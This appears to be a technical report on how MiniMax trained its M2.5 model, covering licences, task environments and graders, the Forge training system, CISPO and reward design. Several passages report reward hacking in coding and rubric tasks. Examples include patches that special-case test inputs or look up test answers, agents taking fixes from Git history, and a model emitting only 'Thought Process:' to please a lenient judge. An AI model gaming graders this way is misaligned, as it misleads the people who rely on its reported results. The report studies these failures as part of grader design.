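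The repository also contains the MiniMax Model License, dated 13 February (MiniMax, 2026). It gives users a free, worldwide right to use, change and redistribute the model, and it has no rule about the user interface. Anyone who redistributes the model or offers a product that uses it must include a copy of the agreement and mark any files they have changed. A user who sues MiniMax claiming that the model infringes their intellectual property loses the licence on the day they file. Singapore law applies, and disputes go to arbitration there.

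This second document also lists prohibited uses. Some of the bans, such as those on breaking the law or exploiting children, would hardly affect an ordinary business. The ban on supporting "any military purpose" is much broader and would exclude defence contractors.

Another clause forbids fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, or that create or change a binding obligation. This could matter a great deal because MiniMax promotes the model as an agent. Read literally, the clause would stop an agent from ordering supplies or accepting a contract without a person's approval. It is unclear how MiniMax would apply it to small routine purchases.

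It is also unclear how the modified MIT licence and the Model License relate to each other. The Hugging Face page names only the modified MIT licence, but the Model License expressly covers the trained weights. The safest course for a business would be to follow both, by displaying the model's name and avoiding the prohibited uses.

MiniMax calls M2.5 open-source, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of the term, has not approved the modified MIT licence. The Model License would not meet that definition either, because open-source licences may not exclude a field of use such as defence. The Index also found no training data or training code, so other developers cannot repeat M2.5's training.

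## The tasks and graders used to train M2.5

The further training that produced M2.5 required many tasks and a way to judge each attempt. MiniMax builds these as environments, which usually include an automatic grader. It trained M2.5 on more than 200,000 environments in 13 programming languages, including Go, Rust, Java and Python. MiniMax reported about half as many environments for M2.1.

Many of these environments probably share the same code. In late January, MiniMax counted just over 10,000 pull requests that it could run and more than 140,000 tasks made from them, or about 14 tasks per pull request. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), an article about the training system, gives a looser figure for M2.5 of "over a hundred thousand" harnesses and environments.

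MiniMax also wrote that it had turned most of the tasks its own staff perform into training environments, and that it had hundreds of thousands of such environments. That total presumably includes the GitHub tasks. MiniMax did not give a separate count for its workplace tasks or explain how it graded them.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the fullest account of the data, but it covers the models up to M2.7, M2.5's successor, and does not always specify which model used which tasks. MiniMax described the pull-request, application and search methods in January as part of M2.1's training, so it was already using them before M2.5. The terminal method and most of the office methods appear only in the May report. Some of the data certainly came too late for M2.5, since MiniMax credits "new full-stack repository data" for M2.7's 13-point lead over M2.5 on a test of building whole code projects.

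### From a pull request to a training task

Suppose a programmer repairs a Java calendar library that crashes on 29 February, and submits the new code and a test for that date in a pull request linked to the bug report. MiniMax would turn it into a task in these steps:

1. A filter checks that the project's licence is permissive, that its maintainers merged the change, and that the change comes with relevant tests.
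2. A coding agent builds a container, a package holding the system software, Java tools and libraries that the project needs. The agent writes a build script, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. For languages where this often fails, MiniMax's specialists adjust the agent's procedure.
3. MiniMax labels the pull request as a bug fix, since other kinds of change need different graders.
4. The pipeline picks out the same two groups of tests that SWE-bench uses, here the 29 February test and the library's older tests. It keeps the task only if the original repair passes them all.
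5. A model compares the bug report with the tests and adds any essential information that the report lacks. If the report said only that leap years were broken, the model might add which date the function should return.

The fifth step guards against unfair tasks like the scikit-learn one that OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

MiniMax then makes variants of the task. It can insert more bugs into the library, or merge the repair with a neighbouring change to give the agent more to do. It can also give the agent the faulty code and ask for a test that exposes the bug. For a code review, the agent reads a change and looks for defects without running any code.

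The grader depends on the kind of task:

| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Repair a bug | The test for the bug now passes, and the older tests still pass |
| Add a feature | The tests that came with the original feature pass |
| Make code faster | The tests still pass and show a stable, significant gain in speed |
| Write a test | The new test fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code |
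| Review a change | A second language model confirms the findings |

New features need their own rule because their tests often call functions that did not exist before. For example, if the calendar library gained a function for counting working days, a test of that function would not compile with the old code. For speed improvements, the slow version already gives correct answers, so no test goes from failing to passing. MiniMax instead looks for tests whose running time clearly changed. It does not say how much of the original programmer's speed gain the model has to match.

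MiniMax used graded tasks in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, it used the grader to filter out failed trajectories and trained the model to imitate the rest. In reinforcement learning, the grade was the main part of the reward. Each attempt at a coding task needs its own container, and by January MiniMax could start more than 5,000 containers within ten seconds.

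### Wrong repairs that pass the tests

A programmer who writes a test for a pull request already has the right fix and usually wants only to stop the same bug from returning, so the test may accept fixes that are wrong in other ways. For example, a patch that made the calendar library treat every year as a leap year would pass a test that checked only 29 February 2024.

Tests that accept wrong patches are common in public training data. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. They had a model write plausible but wrong patches and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned full reward.

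They then strengthened the tests for 4,889 of these tasks and trained two copies of a small model on them, one with the stricter tests and one with the original graders. The copy trained with stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. The other never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps, although it appeared to have mastered more of its training tasks. The models had only 4 billion parameters and most of the study's comparisons rest on single runs, so the effect on a model of M2.5's size could differ.

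MiniMax compares descriptions with tests, which should catch many tasks that require something the bug report never mentions. This check is less likely to catch tests that are too lenient, because finding those usually requires running a wrong patch and seeing it pass. MiniMax does not mention trying wrong patches on its bug-fix tests.

A lenient test does harm only when a model submits a wrong patch that passes it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this had happened in the data used to train an open coding model. Rajan ran 873 accepted patches that differed from the correct repair, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One patch treated the test's exact input as a special case. Another checked for the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. The bugs in that data were artificial, like those in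 some of MiniMax's variants, but a second set based on real code changes gave a similar rate of 5.4%. No person checked these verdicts.

The test-writing tasks have a related weakness. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test can fail on faulty code and pass on the correct repair, but still accept a wrong repair. MiniMax had already encountered this problem with M1, whose simple tests accepted many bad repairs. For M2.1, it used model-written patches to create test-writing examples. Those patches could have served as wrong answers for a test to catch, but MiniMax does not say whether it used them that way.

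An agent may also find the answer without solving the task. Many containers include the project's Git history, a record of its changes that can contain the later fix. Liu and colleagues ran 60 trials of a related benchmark in which an agent had access to this history and the internet, and in 17 of them the agent took the answer from the history. MiniMax does not say whether it removes the history from its containers.

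### Grading a whole application

For tasks that involve building a new application, MiniMax's engineers write templates that specify, for example, the programming tools and a realistic use, because they cannot take the tests from an existing project. One language model turns the templates into many different requests, and another rejects requests that are vague or technically unreasonable.

The engineers also wrote long instructions for the model that produces the example trajectories. MiniMax's early models overused gradient backgrounds on web pages, so the instructions included design rules. They also told the model to write a specification before any code, keep a to-do list, and test its own work. MiniMax then removed parts of these instructions from the training examples. The new model was trained on short requests followed by careful work, so it learned to work that way without being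 told to.

This probably explains some of the behaviour that MiniMax advertised in M2.5. MiniMax wrote in its announcement that the model's habit of planning a project before writing code had "emerged during training", but the company's engineers had asked for that habit in the instructions used to create the examples.

To judge a finished application, MiniMax uses a second agent, which it calls Agent-as-a-Verifier. If the request were for a website where people book tennis courts, the verifier would check it at three levels:

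- **Execution:** The program has to install, build and start, and its pages must load without errors. A failure here ends the attempt.
- **Interaction:** The verifier controls a browser through a program called Playwright. It might choose a court, fill in the form and check that the booking appears.
- **Appearance:** The verifier judges the layout, colours and general design.

The verifier marks each check as a pass or a fail and must give evidence for the result. The score is the share of checks passed. This method can catch a button that looks right but does nothing, which a grader working from a screenshot would miss.

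Such a verifier's reliability depends on the question it has to answer. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could judge which of two web applications was better. Human experts agreed with the reference verdict 84.6% of the time and the best model 70.3%. An agent that operated each application and scored it separately agreed only 60.6% of the time, partly because it often failed to carry out actions that the applications supported. Such an agent would mark down a good application because of the agent's own mistakes.

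Newer verifiers have done better on narrow questions about function. The verifier in *Vision2Web* (2026) matched human verdicts on 218 of 250 checks (87%). The one in *Video2Code* (2026) agreed with people 96% of the time on whether an action worked, and its scores for appearance were within ten points of human scores in 70% of cases. In *EvoWeb* (2026), the automatic grader's scores were slightly too high on tests of whether new features worked with the rest of an application, averaging 0.77 compared with 0.72 from people.

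MiniMax's pass-or-fail checks are closer to these narrow questions than to a choice between two designs. People also judge more consistently with a list of specific criteria, which raised agreement between two experts from 65% to 92% in the study by Li and colleagues. But MiniMax has not published how often its verifier agrees with people.

### Terminal tasks from Stack Overflow

To make command-line tasks, MiniMax started with questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It kept well-rated questions that had an accepted answer and that an agent could work on in a Linux container. For example, a question about deleting old log files might become a container with 50 log files of various ages and an instruction to delete those over 30 days old.

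An agent builds the container and writes a test, which in this example could check which files remain. MiniMax runs the test and has the agent repair it if it fails. It then rewrites the instruction in several ways, leaving out hints such as file paths, and uses the same tests for every version, which discourages tests that depend on one version's wording. MiniMax then removes the easiest tasks and favours those that models often fail.

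A model writes these tests, unlike the tests in a pull request, which come from the project's own programmers. Model-written tests can be badly wrong. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block bad patches also rejected the correct patch. But blocking bad patches is harder than checking a folder of log files, and MiniMax's cycle of running and repairing its tests should remove many errors.

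Because MiniMax prefers difficult tasks, it would tend to discard those with lenient tests, which make them look easy. It would be more likely to keep a task whose test wrongly rejects good answers, because the task would look hard.

### Search questions with hidden clues

MiniMax makes search questions by having an agent explore the web and then disguising what it found. In an example from January, the agent began with Brazil's national football team and reached the 1950 World Cup, then the referee George Reader, who later became chairman of an English club that won the 1976 FA Cup final.

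Naming the tournament and the final would have made the question easy to look up, so MiniMax described the tournament as "a World Cup with a unique format and no knockout stage" and the final as a second-division club's victory over a much stronger one. It removed other clues, such as a player's age at death. Such changes raised the average number of steps needed to answer a question from 7.9 to 9.9.

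The grader checks both the answer and the evidence behind it. Each task specifies the evidence required, and MiniMax accepts a trajectory only if the agent retrieved that evidence, so a correct answer from memory fails. Rewarding answers from memory might also teach the model to guess. Research reports have no single correct answer, so a model grades them on factual accuracy and on how openly they deal with uncertainty and risk.

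### Spreadsheets, reports and slides

Professionals in finance, law and the social sciences helped MiniMax set the requirements for M2.5's office tasks and build some of the data. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes how the company produced such tasks in large numbers. MiniMax started with GDPval, OpenAI's collection of office assignments, and used public lists of occupations to generate more tasks, each with its own supporting documents. The example trajectories came from other models that MiniMax does not name.

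To create spreadsheet tasks, an agent performs a series of operations on a real workbook. MiniMax takes the answer from the result and then writes a question to fit it. To grade an attempt, a program recalculates every formula in the submitted workbook and compares the values with the correct ones, cell by cell.

This is probably the most objective grader MiniMax uses for office work, but it may accept a typed number where a spreadsheet needs a formula. If a cell should contain the total of 12 monthly figures, both give the same value, so both would pass unless MiniMax also inspects the formulas, which it does not mention doing. The typed number will be wrong as soon as somebody changes one of the monthly figures.

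Grading reports and memos requires more judgement. MiniMax uses a list of criteria covering good and bad behaviour, critical errors, depth of reasoning and suitability for the region, and it removes trajectories that invent data or sources. For slides, it combines checks of function and layout with a model that scores an image of the finished page.

### Grading errors that a model can exploit

Training can still work with a faulty grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, lenient tests of short programs inflated the training score by about eight points but made almost no difference to performance on new problems.

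Grading errors do much more damage when a model can learn to cause them. One judge in the review tended to approve any answer that began like reasoning. After a model was trained with this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Most of MiniMax's graders run code or inspect a finished product, so such a crude trick would fail. The criteria for reports are easier to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training under a weak judge with training under a strong one, using medical and scientific questions. Under the weak judge, the model's reward kept rising sharply while its score from a panel of better judges levelled off, so anyone tracking only the reward would have thought the model was still improving.

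Developers can reduce such errors by reading trajectories during training and repairing the graders. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that, even after checks before training, 114 collections of environments needed 305 repairs during the run. Some had revealed the answer to the agent, and others had contained tasks with no description. MiniMax reports studying faulty cases to improve its graders for reasoning problems, but it gives no error rates for its reasoning, coding or office graders.

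## Forge: reinforcement learning on long agent tasks

MiniMax trained M2.5 on these tasks with Forge, a reinforcement learning system it built for agents. During M2.5's training, Forge processed millions of samples a day, with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. MiniMax published its *Forge* article on 13 February, the day after the announcement, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* added detail in May.

Both explain how the system works but give little evidence of how much each part contributes. The May report includes experiments on M2's architecture and on interleaved thinking, but none that removes or replaces a part of Forge. MiniMax has published a controlled comparison only for the learning algorithm, CISPO, which it tested on a different model in 2025. For the other parts, the best evidence comes from groups that built similar systems.

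### Three conflicting aims

MiniMax wanted Forge to have high throughput (as many tokens per second as possible), stability (steady improvement of the model) and flexibility (working with any harness). It defines the goal as maximizing throughput multiplied by the average improvement from each sample, while limiting how much the updates vary and how far the final model falls short of the best possible result. MiniMax gives no values for these limits.

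The aims conflict because one attempt at a task may take seconds and another may take hours. If the system waits for the slowest attempt before each update, processors sit idle. If it trains on whatever finishes first, the early training data is mostly short, easy tasks and a cluster of hard ones comes later, which can make training unstable.

Supporting arbitrary harnesses is also difficult because the trainer needs an exact record of the model's input and output at each step, and many harnesses delete or rewrite parts of the conversation without reporting the changes.

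### Training with a harness whose inside is hidden

Forge has three modules. The agent side runs the harnesses and their environments. The training and inference side contains a rollout engine, which generates the model's text, and a train engine, which updates the model and sends the new parameters to the rollout engine. A layer between them contains a gateway server, which passes requests from the harnesses to the model, and a data pool, which stores trajectories until the train engine needs them. The data pool lets generation and training proceed at different speeds.

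MiniMax calls a harness "white-box" if Forge has access to how it manages the context, and "black-box" if Forge receives only its requests to the model. MiniMax can train on a black-box harness because every harness has to call a model, and its settings usually include the address of the model service. MiniMax replaces that address with the gateway's.

MiniMax says little about what the gateway records. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, describe how a similar system from NVIDIA handles each call:

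1. The harness sends a request in its usual format, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.
2. A proxy, which plays the same role as MiniMax's gateway, converts the request for the model being trained.
3. The proxy records the tokens the model read, the tokens it generated and the probability the model gave to each generated token.
4. The proxy converts the answer back to the format the harness expects, and the harness continues as usual.

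When the task ends, a grader scores the result. The system then joins the recorded calls into trajectories and attaches the reward.

The proxy records tokens as well as text because the same word can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might generate "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the trainer, given only the text, might split it into "unh" and "appy". The trainer would then adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose.

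Even with the right tokens, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model may calculate slightly different probabilities. Song, Bai and colleagues correct for this difference in their system for black-box training (*ClawGym II*, 2026). MiniMax had a severe form of this problem with M1, when a mismatch in numerical precision kept the reward from rising at all (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025).

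MiniMax connected hundreds of harness types to Forge, with thousands of tool-call formats. It trained one coding agent, based on the open-source harness OpenCode, entirely as a black box.

### Context management as part of the environment

On long research tasks, old search results and reasoning pile up in the context window. MiniMax found that its earlier models lost track of important information as this happened, even when the window still had room. Many harnesses therefore delete or summarise older material. In MiniMax's web research tests, for example, the harness drops all earlier replies and tool results once the context is more than 30% full.

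A model trained only on complete histories has never met such a cut and may handle it badly. Forge therefore makes the cuts during training too. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes each step with this rule:

`sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)`

Here `sₜ` is everything in the context window before call number *t*, `aₜ` is the model's whole output for that call, and `oₜ` is the result returned. The function `f` is whatever the harness does to produce the next context, `sₜ₊₁`. A simple harness appends the output and result to the context, while another might replace 50,000 tokens with a short summary. Forge treats either kind of update as part of the environment, like the behaviour of a terminal or a website, and uses each pair of `sₜ` and `aₜ` as one training sample.

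Suppose an agent is trying to find out when a factory opened, and its harness will soon delete every web page it has read but keep its notes. If the agent has not written down the date, it will probably fail and earn no reward. Over many attempts, the model should learn to note important facts before they are deleted. MiniMax reports that M2.5 learned to expect these deletions and keep what it needed, but it has not published scores for a model trained without them.

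### How CISPO uses the reward

The learning algorithm applies the reward to each token of an attempt. Generating attempts is slow, so the trainer usually makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the version that produced the attempts. The algorithm corrects for this with a ratio, which is the probability the current model gives a token divided by the probability the older version gave it.

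A large ratio can cause a large, harmful update, so Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, limits the ratio. GRPO, a simpler relative that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task, also limits it.

MiniMax found that these limits hindered M1's training. Words such as "However" and "Wait" often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning, but M1 rarely used them at first. When an update made such a word more likely, its ratio rose quickly and passed the limit. The word then had no effect on the rest of that batch's 16 rounds of updates.

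MiniMax's answer was CISPO, short for Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization. Its objective, as used for the M2 models, is:

`J(θ) = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ sg(r̂ᵢₜ) Âᵢₜ log π_θ(oᵢₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ) ]`

`r̂ᵢₜ = clip( π_θ(oᵢₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ) / π_old(oᵢₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ), 0, 1 + ε )`

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `J(θ)` | The quantity that training tries to increase |
| `θ` | The model's parameters |
| `E` | The average over tasks and the attempts sampled for them |
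| `q` | The task |
| `Σᵢ`, `Σₜ` | Sums over the trajectories in a group of attempts at one task, and over the tokens in each trajectory |
| `N` | The total number of tokens in the group's trajectories |
| `oᵢₜ`, `oᵢ,<ₜ` | Token number *t* of trajectory *i*, and the tokens before it |
| `π_θ`, `π_old` | The probability of that token under the current model, and under the version that generated it |
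| `r̂ᵢₜ` | The token's weight, which is the ratio of those probabilities after clipping |
| `clip` | A function that replaces a value outside the limits with the nearest limit |
| `ε` | The amount by which the weight may exceed 1 |
| `sg` | "Stop-gradient", an instruction to treat the weight as a fixed number |
| `Âᵢₜ` | The advantage, which is positive for tokens to encourage and negative for tokens to discourage |
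| `log` | The natural logarithm |

The lower limit of zero has no effect, because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. *MiniMax-M1* likewise used only an upper limit in practice.

### One token under PPO and CISPO

Suppose the model wrote "Wait", which had a probability of 0.010, in a successful attempt. The first update raises the probability to 0.015, so the ratio is 1.5. Let the advantage be 1 and the upper limit 1.2 for both algorithms.

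PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio and by the clipped ratio, then keeps the smaller result, which here is 1.2 instead of 1.5. If a further update raised the probability from 0.0150 to 0.0151, the result would still be 1.2. Because a small change in the probability doesn't change the result, the token's gradient, which the trainer uses to adjust the parameters, is zero.

CISPO also reduces the weight to 1.2, but multiplies it by the logarithm of the current probability. The same small rise in probability increases that logarithm by about 0.0066 and CISPO's result by about 0.008, before division by the number of tokens. The gradient is still positive, so the token continues to affect training.

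The upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.90 can rise only to 1, so its ratio cannot exceed 1.11. PPO drops a token only when its probability has already moved far in the desired direction. If "Wait" had become more likely but came from a failed attempt, PPO would still lower its probability.

CISPO's clipping makes the gradient slightly biased, which MiniMax accepted in return for using every token.

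### Tests of CISPO

MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO, a version of GRPO that raises the upper limit. It trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with each algorithm and tested the resulting models on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. CISPO scored higher than both after the same number of training steps and matched DAPO's score with half as many steps.

Other researchers have also found CISPO useful. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that CISPO's results barely changed over a wide range of clipping limits, while methods like DAPO and GRPO were highly sensitive to them. GSPO was also insensitive to the limit, but some of its runs suddenly got worse partway through. In *Grounded in Reality* (2025), which trained models to ask useful questions in conversation, CISPO's reward rose faster than GRPO's. After 385 steps, CISPO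 did best at choosing what to ask and about as well as GRPO at choosing when to stop.

These results make CISPO one of the better-supported parts of Forge. But none of the experiments involved agents making hundreds of tool calls, so they don't show how large CISPO's advantage was for M2.5.

### The composite reward

Because a coding task's result comes only at the end of a trajectory, MiniMax adds smaller rewards along the way. The reward at step *t* is:

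`rₜ = α × rₜ(process) + β × rₜ(speed) + rₜ(performance)`

The performance reward comes from the task's grader. The process reward penalises faults such as mixing languages or writing a tool call in the wrong format, and favours well-structured reasoning. The speed reward is higher when the agent finishes sooner than a reference time. MiniMax has not published `α` and `β`, the weights on the process and speed rewards. If `α` were too large, the model could get more reward from correctly formatted tool calls than from solving the task.

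MiniMax then calculates each step's advantage from its "reward-to-go", the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

`Âᵢₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T − Bᵢ`

`T` is the last step, and `Bᵢ` is a baseline that makes the advantages vary less. MiniMax says it calculates the baseline for each trajectory but doesn't say how. For M1, it compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group.

Imagine a repair that takes four calls to the model. The second call contains a formatting error worth −0.1, the repair succeeds and earns 1 at the end, and the baseline is 0.5. Leaving speed aside, the advantages are:

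| Call | Reward at this call | Reward-to-go | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the file | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2. Search, with a formatting error | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3. Edit the code | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4. Run the tests | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The third and fourth calls are not penalized for an earlier error. However, the final reward of 1 counts equally for all four calls, whether or not they helped. Reward-to-go therefore makes better use of the small rewards along the way, but it cannot identify which call found the bug. MiniMax also gives a version that discounts later rewards, so earlier calls would get less credit for the final result. It does not state the discount.

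Credit is harder to assign when a harness uses several agents. A sub-agent may do a good job of searching the code for the main agent, even if the repair then fails for another reason. Song and colleagues left sub-agents' calls and context summaries out of training because they could not tell how much credit each deserved. Xu and colleagues treated every model call as a separate sample with the full reward for the task, and saw significant reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the work properly. Forge supports sub-agents and uses individual calls as samples, but MiniMax does not explain how it divides the reward among agents.

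### Training on several kinds of task at once

MiniMax mixed reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks throughout training. A model trained only on agent tasks may get worse at reasoning or general knowledge, and if it trains on one kind of task after another, each stage can undo some of what it learned in the last.

Over several stages, the mixture shifted from reasoning and general tasks toward coding and agent tasks. MiniMax also raised the difficulty and maximum context length separately for each kind of task, so that the model learned to make short sequences of decisions before long ones.

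MiniMax says this improved all four areas but has not published a comparison with training in sequence. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes an experiment with joint training on mathematics and code, in which performance in both kept improving along a predictable curve. That result supports mixing two closely related subjects but is weaker evidence for combining them with web research and office work.

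### Windowed scheduling

A few slow attempts can hold up a whole batch. *Heddle* (2026) measured agent training runs in which the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. According to *Seer* (2025), the last phase of generation, when only the longest attempts are still running, can take nearly half of the total time. *DORA* (2026) points out that long attempts are often the most informative, so discarding them would waste useful data.

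Forge puts the attempts in a queue and lets the trainer take finished ones in any order, but only from a window at the front. The window moves forward only when the trainer has taken the attempt at the head of the queue. MiniMax gives the example of a window covering 30% of the queue, or three places in a queue of ten.

Suppose ten attempts start together and finish after these times:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
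|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 5 | 40 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 30 | 2 | 7 |

At first the window covers attempts 1 to 3. Attempts 9, 7 and 6 finish early but have to wait because they are outside it. At minute 5 the trainer takes attempt 1, and the window moves to attempts 2 to 4. The trainer takes attempt 3 at minute 6 and attempt 4 at minute 8, then must wait until minute 40 for attempt 2. The window then jumps to attempts 5 to 7, because the trainer has already taken 3 and 4. The trainer can quickly work through the rest.

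| Rule | Attempts available to the trainer by minute 10 | Slow attempts among the first five taken |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Window of three | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Whichever finishes first | 8 | 0 of 2 |

The window keeps the trainer busier than strict order does and still spreads the slow attempts across training, but processors have to wait if an attempt near the front takes very long. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that a 30% window greatly reduced idle time and kept the mix of tasks close to that of strict order, but it gives no measurements.

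There may be other ways to avoid favouring easy tasks. *VenusRL* (2026) argues that a system can prioritise short attempts without neglecting long ones if it limits how far generation may run ahead of training. Once the limit stops new attempts from starting, the short ones finish and the system can work on the long ones. MiniMax has not compared its window with this approach. According to *Seer*, many developers still prefer to wait for every attempt to finish, because training only on data from the current model gives the steadiest results.

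### Merging shared text

Each call repeats the earlier steps, so the samples from a task overlap heavily, and a trainer that handles them separately processes the same text repeatedly. Forge combines the samples into a tree. The shared text is the trunk, which the trainer processes once, and each sample's own text is a branch. The trainer keeps the branches separate by preventing tokens in one from using information from another.

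The saving depends on how much text the samples share. In both of these examples, they have 100,000 tokens in common:

| | 100 samples with 1,500 tokens of their own | 16 samples with 2,000 tokens of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed separately | 10,150,000 | 1,632,000 |
| Tokens processed after merging | 250,000 | 132,000 |
| Reduction | 40.6 times | 12.4 times |

MiniMax first reported "a 40x training speedup", then changed this to "up to 40×" in the May report. The later wording is more accurate, since a saving of that size requires a lot of overlap. MiniMax does not say which tasks produced the speedup. Token counts are only a rough guide to time, because every token in a branch must still be compared with the whole trunk.

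The method should not change what the model learns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tree Training* that training on every branch separately is equivalent to processing each token once and weighting it by the share of branches that contain it. A token in three of four branches, for example, gets a weight of three-quarters. The trainer must also let every branch influence the gradient for the shared text, which the caches used in ordinary text generation do not do.

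Merging is easier in M2.5 because it uses full attention. In a model with Lightning Attention, each branch would also need the running summary from the point where it split from the trunk. *HARTS* (2026) describes a later system for models that mix the two kinds of attention.

Independent measurements show smaller gains than MiniMax's. Wang and colleagues made training up to 6.2 times faster. Xu and colleagues joined calls that continued the same conversation, which reduced 1,185 training samples to 218 and cut the time for three training steps from 189.5 minutes to 35.2, making them 5.4 times faster. Large trees can also be too big for memory. One of Wang and colleagues' trees had 83,000 different tokens, but only 60,000 fitted at once. Simply cutting it up repeated some tokens and raised the number to process to 102,000, so they avoided the repetition by passing stored results and gradients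 between the pieces.

Some of the difference may arise because MiniMax compared its method with processing every sample separately. If a harness only adds to the conversation, a trainer can process the whole trajectory as one text without building a tree. For the 50-step trajectory described earlier, that alone reduces about 2.5 million tokens to 100,000. MiniMax's 40-fold figure may therefore include savings that a simpler trainer could also achieve. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* had already described a similar tree method in October 2025.

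### Generating attempts faster

Merging speeds up the updates, but generating the attempts usually takes longer than the updates do. Forge speeds up generation with M2.5's multi-token prediction modules. The modules' predictions would become less accurate as training changes the main model, so MiniMax keeps training the modules to match it.

Forge also reads prompts and writes answers in separate services, because a long prompt can otherwise delay answers already in progress. It uses prefix caching, with one store shared by all the servers. When a request arrives, Forge compares the wait at a busy server that already holds the relevant data with the overhead of moving that data to another server. MiniMax has not published how much time each of these measures saves.

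### Does training in many harnesses help?

MiniMax supported so many harnesses because its models' scores varied greatly between them. It hoped that training on a variety of harnesses would help M2.5 work in unfamiliar ones, and it reports consistent improvements even with black-box agents. Other groups have tested parts of this idea on smaller models.

Training a model in the harness it will later use can help a great deal. Xu and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in four coding harnesses and tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it was trained in. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the score rose from 3.8% to 26.4%. In Claude Code it rose from 29.8% to 34.6%, and in a harness called Pi from 34.2% to 40.4%. In Qwen Code, made by the model's own developer, it rose only from 34.6% to 35.2%. The model could already repair many of the benchmark's bugs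 in other harnesses, so most of the gain in Codex probably came from learning to use unfamiliar tools.

One model can also learn to work in several harnesses. Song and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on general computer tasks in Claude Code and in OpenClaw, a harness for personal assistants. Training separately in each harness raised the model's scores by 14.8 points in Claude Code and 10.0 in OpenClaw. A model trained in both did about as well as the specialised version in each harness, or slightly better.

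It is less clear how well these skills carry over to a harness the model has never used. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, trained one model in ZeroClaw, a lighter relative of OpenClaw, and another in three harnesses. These are the percentages of everyday assistant tasks they completed:

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
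| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

The model trained only in ZeroClaw improved by 3.3 and 4.6 points in the harnesses it had not seen. Training in all three worked much better, and even helped slightly in ZeroClaw. But the second model was trained in every harness used for the test, so its results don't show how it would do in a fourth. Before reinforcement learning, both models also learned to imitate successful trajectories from M2.5, so some of the benefit may have come from imitating M2.5.

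In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reinforcement learning more carefully and found a much smaller gain. They took a model that had already learned by imitation and trained it on attempts from four coding harnesses. Its average score in those harnesses rose by 0.5 or 0.8 percentage points, depending on how they compared the rewards. Neither version improved significantly in a fifth harness kept out of training. The choice of harness affected scores far more, with a gap of 7.1 points between the best and worst.

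Their model had only 8 billion parameters and solved fewer than one task in ten even in the best harness. It also learned from a fixed set of old attempts, while M2.5 kept producing new ones as it improved. M2.5 may therefore have gained much more from Forge's variety of harnesses. To measure that gain, MiniMax would have to train a second copy of the model in only a few harnesses, then test both copies in a harness that neither had used. It has not published such a test.

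## Parallel tool calls, running time and price

Forge's reward for finishing quickly is the closest link between M2.5's training and the "parallel programming" that the press reported before the release. MiniMax added it because reinforcement learning usually rewards only a correct result, so an agent that fixes a bug in five minutes gets the same reward as one that takes twenty. According to MiniMax, such training produces agents that are "correct but slow in practice".

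### The completion-time reward

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* defines the reward as:

`r(speed) = h(T_completion / T_baseline)`

`T_completion` is the attempt's wall-clock time, `T_baseline` is a reference time, and `h` is a function that decreases as the ratio grows. `T_completion` includes the time that tools and sub-agents take, so the model can get a higher reward by making independent calls in parallel. It can also do so by reasoning more briefly or skipping a step, because the formula has no term specifically for parallel calls. `T_completion` also includes delays that the model cannot control, such as a busy server, and these add some random error to the reward.

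MiniMax has not published `h` or explained how it chooses the reference time. It also doesn't say whether the model receives the speed reward once or at every step. Forge adds up the rewards over an attempt, so a positive speed reward at every step would give a larger total to attempts with more steps, which would partly defeat its purpose. Giving the reward once, at the end, would avoid this problem.

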